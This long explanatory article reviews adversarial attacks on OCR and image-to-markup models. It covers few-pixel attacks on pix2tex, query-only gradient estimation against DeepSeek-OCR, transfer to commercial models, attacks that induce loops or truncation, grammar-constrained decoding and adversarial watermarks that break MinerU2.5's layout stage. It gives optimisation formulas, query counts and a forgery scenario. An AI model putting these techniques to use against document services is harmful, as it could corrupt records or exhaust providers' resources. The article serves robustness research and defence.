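The middle column is the paper's lenient success rate, which measures how often the LaTeX changed, not how often it was wrong. The researchers report judgements of meaning only for ChatGPT, so the number of harmful changes among the 39 altered pix2tex outputs is unknown.

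Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes more effective as the search area shrinks. Leaving out the blank paper clearly helped. The case for thinning the characters to skeletons is weaker, because searching the full character boxes gave a lower similarity, the quantity the attack was minimising, at all three pixel counts. The success rates are equal at 20 and 25 pixels, and at 15 the skeleton search succeeded on three more images. The skeleton search did better at all three counts only on the share of identical characters. If the team compared the strings position by position, that measure is unreliable, since one character inserted near the start would misalign everything after it.

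The comparison of optimisers also suggests that the search had little information to guide it. The skeleton's similarities in the table match those reported for CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that uses the candidates that did well to decide where to search next. Random search, which makes no such adjustment, produced similarities of 0.79 with 15 pixels and 0.75 with 25, compared with 0.81 and 0.80 for CMA-ES. It was also slightly faster, at 132 seconds against 139. The team attributes this to random search exploring more widely and not getting stuck in local optima. Knowing one damaging position may also do little to help find a better one.

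The altered pixels were probably faint. With the skeleton, the average PSNR was between 55.5 and 57.9 dB. If the team computed it in the usual way, 57.9 dB for 15 altered pixels in a 50-by-400 image means that each one changed by only about 12 grey levels. Even so, the attack changed the output for 38 of 40 images. It's unclear whether almost any 15 faint pixels would have done the same, because the paper doesn't report the result for a single random set of pixels before any search. It also doesn't give the number of queries.

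Other recognisers are also sensitive to single pixels. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) tested Tesseract, an open-source text recogniser, on 100 images of printed four-letter words. In many cases, altering one pixel was enough to make Tesseract read a different English word, the only outcome counted as a success. However, the images were pure black and white, so altering a pixel meant switching it completely from one to the other.

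*AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024), a related attack on image captioners, instead narrows the search to pixels where a captioning network's attention is highest. It then looks for the positions and colours that most reduce the caption's BLEU score, using differential evolution, which makes new candidates by adding the difference between two old ones to a third. The attacker must be able to read the captioning network's internals to get the attention map. The paper's example of such a network, Show-Attend-and-Tell, is also one of its two victims, so only the attack on the other, BLIP, clearly needs nothing from the victim but its output text. Skeletonisation avoids this problem because it needs only the image.

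### From pix2tex to ChatGPT

Yoshida and colleagues also uploaded the images they had optimised on pix2tex to ChatGPT, which they had not used in the optimisation. The formula's meaning changed in ChatGPT's output for 70% of the attacked images and 28% of the clean ones. If the team uploaded all 40 images, those rates correspond to 28 and 11 images, with exact 95% intervals of 53% to 83% and 15% to 44%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

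It is less clear whether the search on pix2tex contributed to that gap, because the team didn't try randomly placed specks on ChatGPT either. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) leaves a similar question open. Perturbations made for one text recogniser also caused errors in Tesseract, and the paper suggests that they may disturb features that different recognisers share, or that Tesseract may just be bad at handling noise. Searching on another model would be worthwhile only if the first explanation is correct.

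The ChatGPT model was GPT-4, and later models may behave differently. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested transfer to current commercial models. The attack optimised perturbations on four open image encoders so that a model would describe one photograph as if it were another. An earlier version had succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra. The new version raised that 40% to 60%, and reached 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures are for 100 pairs of photographs and a perturbation budget of 16 grey levels. At 4 levels, the attack remained weak on both GPT models.

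A language model judged whether each description matched the target photograph. When success instead required every keyword that people had assigned to the target, the success rates fell to 20%, 16% and 48%. The team did not test transcription, where an attacker may need a particular digit and getting the general subject right would not help.

### Estimating a gradient from strings

Sun and colleagues let every pixel change by a small amount, so they can't search over positions as Yoshida and colleagues did. Their attack is zeroth-order, meaning that it uses only the values of a function and never its derivatives. It changes all the pixel values at once in random patterns. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, so estimating a gradient by raising and lowering each one separately would take more than six million queries.

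Let L be the loss computed from the returned string, x′ the current image, and u a random pattern containing one standard normal number for each pixel value. With q such patterns and a probe radius h, the estimated gradient is

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [ L(x′ + h·uᵢ) − L(x′ − h·uᵢ) ] / (2h) · uᵢ

For the untargeted attack, L is the ratio ρ between the returned text and the clean output. Suppose adding a pattern u to the formula image changes the minus in the output to a plus, while subtracting u leaves the output unchanged. The two losses are then 0.92 and 1, so the attack moves the image in the direction of u. If both changes produce the same text, the difference between the losses is zero and u contributes nothing to the direction of the move.

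This works even though the gradient of L itself is zero almost everywhere. The formula estimates the gradient of the average loss over a cloud of images around x′, and h sets the size of the cloud. When the cloud moves a little, the share of its images that the model misreads changes a little too, so the average varies smoothly.

The estimate then goes to Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. In simplified form, the update is

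x′ ← Π( x′ − η · m / √v )

where m and v are those two averages, η is the learning rate, and Π is the same projection as in PGD. On the first step, m/√v equals +1 or −1 for every value with a nonzero estimate, however small the estimate is. Sun and colleagues set η to 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about 7.7 grey levels, and their main budget is 8. The first update therefore uses nearly the whole budget, in a direction based on just four random patterns.

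Each of the 20 rounds takes two probes for each of the four patterns and one more query to check the updated image. With the clean query at the start, the most the attack can use on a page is

1 + (2 × 4 + 1) × 20 = 181

At the prices Daniel van Strien found for the newest readers, 181 queries would cost under two cents, so computing cost is a small obstacle. A commercial service might charge much more, limit the number of requests, or detect 181 nearly identical uploads.

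The team emphasises that the number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the accuracy of the estimate does. For a smooth function of d values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(q/d) when q, the number of patterns, is much smaller than d. With four patterns and 3.1 million values, the cosine is about 0.001, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient. Adding patterns improves the estimate only slowly. To reach a cosine of just 0.01, the attacker would need more than 300 patterns, or over 600 probes, for every step.

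A similar estimator did work on other models when it used more queries. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, used it to make image captioners and question-answering models return a chosen description. They started from an image already optimised on an open encoder, then made 100 queries in each of eight steps. They scored the returned text by its similarity to the target, measured with a text encoder, which can detect a partial match in meaning when the words differ.

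On LLaVA, the average similarity to the target was 0.388 for clean images, 0.400 for images optimised on the open encoder, and 0.542 after the queries. On Img2Prompt, which turns an image into a prompt for a language model, the figures were 0.461, 0.476 and 0.791. Nearly all the improvement on these two models therefore came from using the returned text. The results may somewhat overstate the attack's success, because text encoders both guided the attack and scored it.

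The conditions for attacking LLaVA were easier than for DeepSeek-OCR in several ways. LLaVA took images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have about 150,000 colour values, so 100 patterns give a cosine of about 0.026, more than 20 times as high as for DeepSeek-OCR. The output was also short, and the attacker wanted it to convey a general meaning rather than match an exact string.

### What happened on DeepSeek-OCR

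Sun and colleagues used English pages from OmniDocBench for untargeted attacks and Chinese pages for targeted ones. They chose Chinese because changing a few characters can replace a meaningful field. They gave DeepSeek-OCR the usual instruction to convert the document to Markdown. The model's output also includes the coordinates of each region. The team removed these before comparing outputs so that a one-pixel shift in a box would not count as a reading error.

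None of the nine completed English pages met the success threshold of ρ ≤ 0.05 at a budget of 8 grey levels. The Chinese runs did not change the output. The team also tried pages from DeepSeek-OCR's official examples but left them out of the formal count. One of these was the page whose output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. On another, a targeted attack cut the output from 4,182 characters to 1,151 but never produced the requested phrase, and no targeted attack succeeded on any other page.

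The untargeted threshold is so strict that an attack can do severe damage and still fail. If a model wrote the first 5% of a page correctly and then stopped, ρ would be 2 × 0.05 / 1.05, or 0.095, and the attack would count as a failure. On the page that grew to 27,411 characters, ρ was 0.0571, so the matching blocks covered only about 1,000 characters, or 13% of the clean text. The attack failed on all nine pages, but it may still have caused serious errors on some of them.

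The nine pages were a pilot. Sun and colleagues plan a larger comparison with budgets of 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, repeated runs, and another zeroth-order method given the same number of queries.

### How the search signal disappears

Part of the difficulty is that saving the image rounds each pixel to a whole grey level, which undoes any change of less than half a level to an unaltered pixel. Sun and colleagues considered probe radii of 0.0001, 1, 2 and 4 levels. With a radius of 0.0001, a random number would have to be 5,000 standard deviations from zero to move a pixel by half a level. Both probes around the clean image would therefore be saved as the same file and give the same text, so the estimated gradient would be zero. With a radius of one level, each probe changes about 62% of mid-grey pixels but about 31% of white ones, because white pixels can't get any brighter.

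The pipeline also saves each probe as a JPEG at quality 95. JPEG represents each 8-by-8-pixel block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. With the standard tables, the rounding steps at this quality range from 1 for some coarse patterns to 12 for one of the finest. Random noise of one grey level gives each pattern a strength of about 1, so on blank paper the finest patterns round to zero. A larger probe radius preserves more of the noise, but the estimate then averages over images further from the current one and is less reliable for a small step.

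Editing one field is harder still because of the way the loss works. Suppose a page has 4,000 characters and the attacker wants to replace 10 of them with 10 others. The clean output already matches the target in 3,990 places, so

L = 1 − (2 × 3,990) / (4,000 + 4,000) = 0.0025

The attack succeeds if it reduces this loss by 95%, to 0.000125. One wrong character leaves a loss of 1/4,000, or 0.00025, which is twice what the rule allows. All 10 new characters must therefore be right and the other 3,990 must stay as they were. (A single extra character would just pass, at 1/8,001, but the criterion is otherwise an exact match.)

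The edit is also hard to search for, because the attacker can improve the loss by at most 0.0025. If a perturbation made the model skip one line of 80 characters elsewhere on the page, the loss would rise by about 0.01, four times as much. Random variation of 1% in the output would also hide the improvement. Scoring only the field, for example by comparing only the text after the word "Total", would avoid this dilution, but the score would still not change until a token in the field did.

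### How the two attacks compare

The difference between 39 successes in 40 and none in nine owes a great deal to how the teams set up their tests.

| | Attack on pix2tex | Attack on DeepSeek-OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Input | one formula | a whole page |
| Allowed change | 15 to 25 pixels | every pixel, by up to 8 levels in the pilot |
| Search signal | cosine similarity of TF-IDF vectors | matching-block ratio |
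| Search method | evolutionary, Bayesian or random | estimated gradient with Adam |
| Queries per image | not reported | up to 181 |
| Untargeted success | similarity below 1 | ratio of 0.05 or less |
| Best result | 39 of 40 | 0 of 9 |
| Targeted attack | not tried | no successes |

The DeepSeek-OCR page that grew to 27,411 characters would count as a success under the pix2tex rule. Few of the pix2tex formulas would probably count as successes under the DeepSeek-OCR rule, since their average similarity to the clean output never fell below 0.74 in the comparison of search areas. This comparison is only rough because the two similarity measures differ. No experiment has run both methods on the same model.

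A direct comparison would be useful because the pix2tex method avoids two of the difficulties found on DeepSeek-OCR. It searches a much smaller space, and its changes of about 12 grey levels survive rounding. However, 25 specks that disrupt a single formula may do little to a page with thousands of characters. Sun and colleagues list lower-dimensional or structured search as a promising next step. One way to do this would be to perturb only the skeletons of a few important characters.

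In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) attacked TrOCR, a transformer recogniser that writes its transcription token by token, without using its weights. They added accents and other small marks to the letters of English sentences and used differential evolution to find the most damaging ones, guided by the Levenshtein distance of the output. With five marks per sentence, the distance rose from about 0 to 12 edits. They kept 32 candidates and ran 10 rounds, or roughly 350 queries per sentence. This result contradicts, as worded, a later claim by Sun and colleagues that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first attack on a generative OCR model in which the attacker can observe only the decoded string.

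The attack on pix2tex, which IEEE accepted for a 2025 conference, also came earlier. Pix2tex generates LaTeX from an image, so it is closer to a page reader than TrOCR is. Sun and colleagues cite neither paper. They do cite the 2023 work of Zhao, Pang and colleagues, but they describe it as one of several attacks that compute gradients through an open model or the victim, and omit the stage that used only returned text.

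Sun and colleagues may well still be the first in a narrower sense: they used returned text alone to optimise faint noise over a whole page against a vision-language model built for transcription. TrOCR and pix2tex are specialised recognisers, and the 2023 attack on vision-language models targeted captions and answers. Boucher and colleagues used visible marks, and Yoshida and colleagues changed a few pixels.

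## Why do attacked models loop, stop early or write invalid markup?

Sun and colleagues found that attacks made DeepSeek-OCR replace printed words with other plausible ones, repeat a paragraph, stop partway through a page, and insert layout markers and pieces of the prompt into the text. Stray markers or a single missing bracket can make markup invalid. The table shows four types of failure on the running formula, `\frac{a-b}{2}`, and whether a program that receives the output would detect them.

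| Failure | Example | Would a program notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible substitution | `\frac{a+b}{2}` | Only if it checks the content |
| Repetition | `\frac{a-b}{2}` over and over, up to the length limit | Yes, if it checks the length or looks for an end token |
| Truncation | `\frac{a-b}` | Here yes, because the fraction has no denominator |
| Invalid syntax | `\frac{a-b{2}` | Yes, as soon as it parses the text |

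A forger wants valid markup with false content. Loops and syntax errors mostly waste time and computing power. Truncation can be merely disruptive or can help a forger, since a contract missing its last clause is still valid Markdown.

### How a loop starts

A decoder loops when the text it has already written influences its next output more than the image does. Repetition is common in tables and reference lists, so a model learns that a phrase that has occurred twice is likely to occur again. Suppose the decoder gives the next printed sentence a probability of 0.70 and a second copy of the sentence it just wrote 0.20. A perturbation that disrupts the model's tracking of its position on the page might change these to 0.40 and 0.45. Greedy decoding then writes the copy, which raises the probability of a third copy to, say, 0.85, and of later ones to 0.97.

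The model is unlikely to end the loop by producing the end token, because in training that token followed the last words of a page and almost never a repeated paragraph. Random sampling would eventually break the loop, but if the model has a 0.97 probability of repeating the paragraph each time, it would write about 32 more copies on average first.

Page-reading models also loop without an attacker. *Nougat* (Blecher, Cucurull and colleagues, 2023) reports loops on 1.5% of its test pages, and more often on documents unlike the scientific papers the model was trained on. On pages in non-Latin scripts, the model started repeating immediately. The loops generally followed a mistake, and the model could not recover by itself. In some loops the text varied slightly, as when the model alternated between two sentences while changing a few words, or counted its own repetitions in a list of references.

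Teacher forcing never trains the model to continue from a wrong prefix, which helps explain why one mistake can be so harmful. Blecher and colleagues therefore replaced random tokens during training. Their procedure puts at least one wrong token into about one example in ten. Failed conversions fell by 32% on unfamiliar documents, and the team saw no loss of accuracy.

Nougat's developers also built a loop detector, which records the highest raw score the decoder gives any token at each step. It computes the variance of these scores in a sliding window of 15 tokens, then the variance of those variances. In normal text, easy and hard stretches alternate, so this second variance stays high. In a loop, each window looks much like the last, so it drops, even if a few words differ between repetitions. Without a detector, a looping page runs to Nougat's limit of 4,096 tokens, about three times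 the average page's 1,400.

*LOCR* (2024) describes a model, newer than Nougat, that uses positions on the page to guide its decoder. In tests on 1,000 physics papers and 1,000 marketing papers from outside its training data, repetition spoiled 1.3% of the physics pages and 1.8% of the marketing pages, substantially less than with Nougat. Daniel van Strien's test on old pages showed that loops still occurred in 2026.

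### Attacks that keep the model writing

An attacker can also make long output the goal, to slow a service down or raise its costs. The direct way is to lower the probability of the end token at every step. Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *NICGSlowDown*, did this to four small image captioners by minimising

L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ zᵢ(end) − z̄ᵢ ] + λ · (1/n) Σᵢ [ zᵢ(oᵢ) − z̄ᵢ ]

where zᵢ(v) is the raw score of token v at step i, oᵢ is the token that the model currently writes there, and z̄ᵢ is the average score, weighted by probability. The first sum pushes down the end token. The second pushes down the words of the current caption, because a model that has just written a complete sentence has a strong reason to stop, and changing the sentence removes that reason.

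Decoder steps rose by 409–484% with an l2 budget and by 115–380% with an l-infinity budget of about 8 grey levels. The abstract calls the 484% an increase in latency, but the results table gives it as decoder steps. Latency rose by less than 300%. Captions were capped at 60 tokens, which probably limited the largest increases. Two ordinary attacks on accuracy changed the number of steps by between −6% and +87%, which suggests that incorrect captions aren't usually long.

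Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, moved to larger models and combined three losses:

- L₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(end), the average probability of the end token.
- L₂ = Σᵢ KL(pᵢ, uniform), which is smallest when the model finds all tokens equally likely.
- L₃ = −‖[h₁; …; h_N]‖∗, where hᵢ is the model's internal state at step i. The norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it tends to be large when the states point in many different directions.

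BLIP-2's captions averaged 9 tokens on clean images. The first loss alone raised this to 119, the second to 140 and the third to 104, while all three together raised it to 227. Suppressing the end token was therefore less effective than making the model unsure of its words. The extra text was largely invented. Between 47% and 80% of the objects mentioned in the attacked captions were not in the picture, compared with 11% to 24% for clean versions of the same photographs.

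Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, instead try to cause loops. They found that models are much more likely to stop after punctuation than after an adjective, so they weight the end-token loss by the part of speech of the preceding word. A second loss shrinks the model's internal states. Among batches of 20 images, those with more loop-causing images had smaller, less varied states and longer, more repetitive output. This is only a correlation, but an attack based on it drove models to their length limits. With the limits relaxed, output reached up to 367 times its length for unmodified images. Gao and colleagues also got long outputs by pushing the internal states apart, so there seem to be at least two ways to prolong output, making the model repeat itself and making it invent content.

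The three attacks above use gradients, but *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only the length of the returned text. It places small patches on the image, keeps those that produce the longest responses, and varies them to make new candidates. Once a patch works, the attack shrinks the change as far as possible while keeping the output long. The patches cover at most 5% of the image but may be visible.

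The next table gives average lengths in tokens for photographs from the MS-COCO collection. The clean lengths for ChronoPatch follow from its reported percentages.

| Attack | Model | Clean | Attacked | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose Images | BLIP | 10 | 319 | 512 |
| Verbose Images | BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 512 |
| Verbose Images | InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 512 |
| Verbose Images | MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 512 |
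| ChronoPatch | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 128 | 185 | 1,024 |
| ChronoPatch | Qwen3-VL-8B | 403 | 938 | 1,024 |
| ChronoPatch | InternVL3-8B | 244 | 1,022 | 1,024 |

Gao and colleagues' reported 7.87-fold increase is the ratio of the averages over all four models. For individual models, the ratio ranges from 2 to 32 and is largest for those with the shortest clean captions. Random noise had almost no effect. The table omits ChronoPatch's result for BLIP because the reported increase of 48% doesn't match the token counts, which imply about 32%.

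Xing and colleagues also measured repetition as the share of four-word runs that duplicate an earlier one. It rose from 8% to 66% on InternVL3 and from 0.4% to 30% on Qwen3-VL, but only to 3% on LLaVA. The two newer models looped, while LLaVA mostly wrote longer descriptions. On Qwen3-VL, plain random search found a patch that made the output reach the length limit for 63% of images, compared with 96% for the full search, so such patches can't be very rare. With at most 500 queries per service, the attack lengthened responses from three commercial models by 38% to 82%.

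Two common countermeasures helped only partly. A repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that the model has already used, shortened attacked responses by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3. It also changed 94 of 100 clean responses on Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 on InternVL3. Stopping when too much of the recent text repeats shortened attacked responses by 27% and 36%, respectively. Both methods would have to be used carefully in a page reader, because correct HTML tables repeat their cell tags dozens of times.

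### Would page readers run on too?

These experiments used captioners and general vision-language models describing photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about image-to-markup models. An image-to-markup decoder also stops by choosing an end token, and the loops on ordinary pages suggest that some page readers are already close to failing. The attack that sent DeepSeek-OCR into a loop on one page was not designed to lengthen the text. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) also lists a version of these attacks for speech recognisers, which are closer to page readers because they transcribe an input with a definite end.

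That definite end probably makes it harder to lengthen the output, because a transcription is finished when the page is, while a caption can always mention another object. An attacker would have to make the model lose its place or invent text below the last line. The output would also grow by a smaller factor. A ten-token caption can grow fiftyfold before it reaches a limit of 512 tokens, while Nougat's average page can only triple. The page would still gain more tokens, about 2,700 compared with 500 for the caption.

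To truncate a page, the attacker has to raise the end token's probability instead of lowering it. This should be easier than lengthening the page, because the end token has to be chosen only once, whereas lengthening requires suppressing it at every step. The best place to cut is after a complete paragraph or table, where the model already gives the end token some probability and no markup is left unclosed. The output would then parse without error, but a program could still check for missing text by comparing the amount of text with the amount of ink on the page.

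### One missing brace

Deng and colleagues trained their formula-recognition model on examples, without giving it any rules of LaTeX. They suggest that a recurrent language model can learn to count brackets and nesting levels, which would explain why most of its output is well-formed. But nothing forces the model to produce valid LaTeX, and a single wrong token can make the markup invalid.

The harm from a dropped token depends on which token it is. If the model drops any of the four braces among the running formula's nine tokens, LaTeX reports an error. If it drops any of the other five, the result compiles but is wrong. Without the minus sign, for example, the numerator becomes the product ab. The formula also compiles if the model replaces one symbol or digit with another.

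A missing brace in a LaTeX document can do damage far beyond its own formula. LaTeX reads past `\frac{a-b{2}` looking for the closing brace. Depending on how the fraction command is defined, it either stops with an error at the end of the paragraph or takes in everything up to the end of the file. One wrong token out of several thousand can therefore make the user lose the whole page. JSON is just as strict, since a standard parser rejects an entire record over one missing quotation mark. Browsers silently repair many HTML errors and Markdown accepts almost any text, so similar mistakes in those formats do less damage but are harder to notice.

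### Decoding with a grammar

Developers can rule out syntax errors during generation with grammar-constrained decoding, in which a parser follows the text as the model writes it. Each step goes as follows:

1. The parser works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a complete, valid string. The end token belongs to A only if the string is already complete.
2. The decoder computes its usual probabilities p(v).
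3. The software sets the probability of every token outside A to zero. This is the mask.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), with the sum over all u in A

5. The decoder chooses a token from p′, and the parser moves on.

Suppose an attacked model has written `\frac{a-b{2}` and is about to stop. The grammar forbids this, because the numerator is still open.

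| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| end of sequence | 0.95 | 0 |
| `}` | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| `+` | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| all other permitted tokens | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The decoder writes `}` but still can't stop, because the fraction has no denominator, so it probably adds `{2}`, which matches the 2 in the picture. The result, `\frac{a-b{2}}{2}`, compiles and shows a − b2 over 2. With a = 10 and b = 4, a reader who takes b2 as a product gets 1, while the printed formula gives 3. The grammar mask turned a compilation failure, which might have led somebody to look at the page, into a plausible but wrong formula.

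The same can happen with a form. If the schema requires the total to be a number, a model that would have written "illegible" has to produce digits, and 7,250.00 satisfies the schema as well as 1,250.00 does. The probability that the mask removes, 0.95 in the example, is a useful warning, but a service would have to record it separately because the finished text doesn't contain it.

The guarantee also depends on having a grammar. JSON has a short, exact one, but LaTeX documents can define new commands, and Deng and colleagues describe the language as ill-specified, so a practical grammar can cover only part of LaTeX.

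Even with an exact grammar, the mask ensures only that the text so far could still become valid. If generation reaches the token limit before the text is complete, the output is broken. Loops make this likely, because a JSON list can have any number of entries and a looping model can keep adding well-formed ones. The mask also helps the attacker by blocking the end token while a bracket is open. A developer can limit the number of entries or reserve the last few tokens for closing brackets. The file then parses, but if the loop used up the space, any line items further down the invoice are missing.

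## How does a small change to a page spread through a document parser?

A document parser can lose most of a page without misreading any characters. Many parsers first find the regions of a page and then transcribe each one separately, so a paragraph missed in the first step is never transcribed. When Han and colleagues attacked the parser MinerU2.5 with adversarial watermarks, nearly all the damage came from this first step.

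### Two stages

MinerU2.5 is an image-to-markup model with 1.2 billion parameters. As Niu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MinerU2.5*, describe it, the system processes a page as follows:

1. The software resizes the page to 1,036 by 1,036 pixels, and the model lists the regions it finds, giving each a box and a label. This step is layout analysis.
2. The software cuts each region out of the original, full-resolution page. The label determines which instruction accompanies the crop: "Text Recognition:", "Formula Recognition:" or "Table Recognition:". This step is routing.
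3. The same model transcribes each crop.
4. The software joins the transcriptions in reading order.

This two-stage design saves computing time, because much of a page is blank and the computation needed to process a whole page at full resolution grows with the square of the number of image tokens. Niu and colleagues also expect the design to reduce hallucination. They criticise older parsers, which chain together several specialised models, because an error in one model carries over into the next.

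MinerU2.5 uses one model for both layout analysis and transcription, but layout errors can still carry over because the second stage transcribes each crop without the rest of the page. Suppose a page contains the formula `\frac{a-b}{2}`. If layout analysis misses it, the formula is absent from the final document. If the box is too short and cuts off the denominator, the model may transcribe the crop perfectly and still return only a − b. If layout analysis labels the formula as "text", the model receives the instruction for prose.

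The first stage also works from a low-resolution image. It represents the entire layout with a 37 × 37 grid of 1,369 image tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels of the resized page. For an A4 page scanned at 200 dots per inch, each token corresponds to about 45 by 63 pixels of the original scan.

### An attack confined to watermark strokes

Han and colleagues start with an ordinary watermark, the word "confidential" repeated diagonally across the page in 24-pixel type at 30% opacity. The strokes cover about 8% of the page. The attack may then change only the pixels inside those strokes:

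x′ = clip( x_w + M · 0.5 · tanh ω )

Here x_w is the page with the ordinary watermark, M is 1 on the strokes and 0 elsewhere, and ω contains one number per pixel, which the optimiser adjusts. The clip function keeps brightness between 0 and 1. Since tanh ω lies between −1 and 1, a stroke pixel can change by up to half the brightness range, about 16 times the usual budget of 8/255. On white paper, a stroke starts at a brightness of 0.7 and can end anywhere from 0.2 (dark grey) to 1 (white). The earlier FAWA attack on a text recogniser also hid its perturbation in a watermark, but it optimised the perturbation to make the recogniser output a chosen text.

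Han and colleagues instead attack the encoder alone, as Mei and colleagues did. Let zᵢ be the feature vector of image token i on the clean page and zᵢ′ the vector for the same token on the attacked page. The loss for that token is

ℓᵢ = max( 0, cos(zᵢ, zᵢ′) )

which reaches zero when the two vectors are at right angles. Pushing them further apart earns nothing, so the optimiser can work on other tokens.

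Averaging this loss over the page has a drawback. If most tokens are already badly disturbed, the average is low even if one small region is almost intact, and that region may contain the answer to a question or a whole paragraph. The team therefore divides the tokens into R groups, computes the average loss sᵣ in each, and minimises

L = (1/β) · log( (1/R) Σᵣ exp(β sᵣ) )

with β set to 10. This is a smooth version of taking the maximum, so it gives most weight to the groups that the attack has disturbed least. For MinerU2.5 the groups are the nine cells of a three-by-three grid. Suppose eight cells have an average loss of 0.1 and the ninth has 0.6. An ordinary average would give the ninth cell 11% of the weight in the gradient, while the grouped loss gives it 95%.

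Another term discourages large or rough changes, and the search runs for 250 updates. The grouped loss raised the success rate from 88% to 97% on Qwen2.5-VL, a general model answering questions about documents, but only from 70% to 72% on InternVL2.5. The team reports no such comparison for MinerU2.5, so the benefit for page parsing is unknown.

In the MinerU2.5 experiment, the attack disturbed only the features of the resized page used for layout analysis. The full parser then processed the saved image. On OmniDocBench's 1,651 pages, the attack raised the text edit distance by 0.775 over an ordinary watermark and badly damaged tables and formulas. The table score, TEDS, was 0.846 on clean pages, 0.810 with the ordinary watermark and 0.167 with the adversarial one. The formula score, CDM, fell to 0.097, and the edit distance for reading order rose to 0.841. Under the benchmark's formula,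 these figures give an overall score of about 14 out of 100.

The result applies to the September 2025 release of the model. Han and colleagues did not test the successor described in *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026).

### Tracing the damage to the layout

Poor output alone doesn't show which stage failed. To find out, Han and colleagues took 200 random pages and swapped the layouts (the boxes and labels) of the clean and attacked versions. In one run, the parser transcribed the attacked pixels using the clean page's layout. In another, it transcribed the clean pixels using the attacked page's layout.

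| Boxes and labels | Pixels | Text edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | Attacked | 0.847 |
| Clean | Attacked | 0.072 |
| Attacked | Clean | 0.843 |

Without the attack, these pages scored between 0.055 and 0.062, depending on whether they carried an ordinary watermark. Restoring the layout therefore removed almost all the damage, while restoring the pixels removed almost none. This is much better evidence of cause than a correlation between bad layouts and bad text, because the team changed one factor and kept the other fixed.

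The attack's small effect on the crops is weaker evidence that the recognition stage is robust, because the attack never targeted them. The same encoder processes the resized page and the crops, so a likely explanation is the difference in scale. The optimiser tuned the strokes for a page of 1,036 by 1,036 pixels, but the crops come from the page at its original resolution. A similar effect occurred on Qwen2.5-VL, where limiting the longest side of the attacked pages to between 1,280 and 1,920 pixels cut the success rate from 98% to between 17% and 25%. An attacker could include the crops in the objective, which might damage both stages at once.

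On 37 of the 200 attacked pages, layout analysis found no regions. Across all 200, the share of real content inside detected regions fell from 90% to 41%. The empty pages account for only part of the damage, because even if all 37 are among the 191 pages with a text score and each scores 1, the others still average about 0.81. A program can easily flag an empty file, but it may mistake a page with a few surviving paragraphs for a short document.

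Exchanging layouts doesn't separate missing boxes from misplaced ones. Nguyen and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, studied misplaced boxes directly. They tested models such as LayoutLMv3, which receive words and their boxes from a separate text recogniser and then extract fields or answer questions rather than convert images to markup. The attacker moved the boxes without changing the words or the image, and had to keep the intersection over union (IoU) of the old and new boxes at or above 0.6. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

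The attack applied PGD to the model's internal word vectors, together with a small network that converts those vectors into boxes around whole lines of text. The table gives the fall in LayoutLMv3's F1 score, which combines the share of extracted fields that are correct with the share of true fields found.

| Documents | Random shifts | Optimised shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Forms (FUNSD) | 7.9 | 13.3 |
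| Receipts (CORD) | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Receipts (SROIE) | 0.5 | 5.6 |

With a stricter overlap limit of 0.9, random shifts on the forms lowered performance by only 0.5 points, while optimised shifts still lowered it by 6.5. Moving word boxes did much less harm than moving line boxes. At the looser limit, random shifts of word boxes lowered performance by about 0.3 points and optimised shifts by about 1.3.

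These losses are small next to the collapse of MinerU2.5, but the models in this study kept every word. In a parser that cuts out crops, a misplaced box also removes content. For a line of text 600 pixels long and 30 pixels high, an overlap of 0.6 allows the box to move 150 pixels sideways, cutting off a quarter of the line, or 7.5 pixels up or down, cutting off a quarter of the letters' height. An attacker who can change only the image can't place the boxes directly, so the results don't show how easily a perturbation could produce these shifts.

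### Which models and readers the watermark affects

The watermark doesn't need to cover the text to disrupt reading. Han and colleagues compared watermarks placed mostly over text with watermarks of equal area placed mostly on blank paper. On Qwen2.5-VL, the success rates were 97% over text and 99% on blank paper, even though the blank-paper watermarks covered only about 1% of the dark pixels in text blocks. On InternVL2.5, the rates were 64% over text and 22% on blank paper.

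The team suggests that the difference comes from how the models process a page. Qwen2.5-VL encodes the page as a single grid, so a change in the margin can affect the features of a distant paragraph. InternVL2.5 cuts the page into tiles and encodes each separately, along with a thumbnail of the whole page. MinerU2.5's encoder comes from the related Qwen2-VL and processes the resized page in one piece, so it may be closer to Qwen2.5-VL, but the team did not run the placement test on it.

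Random noise in the watermarks on blank paper succeeded only 2% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 3% on InternVL2.5. It did as little harm as in the team's main experiment.

A watermark made for one model sometimes worked on another. The next table gives success rates on 200 pages, counting only questions that the second model answered correctly on the clean page.

| Made for | Tested on | Ordinary watermark | Adversarial watermark |
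|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | LLaVA-1.6 (Vicuna) | 24% | 66% |
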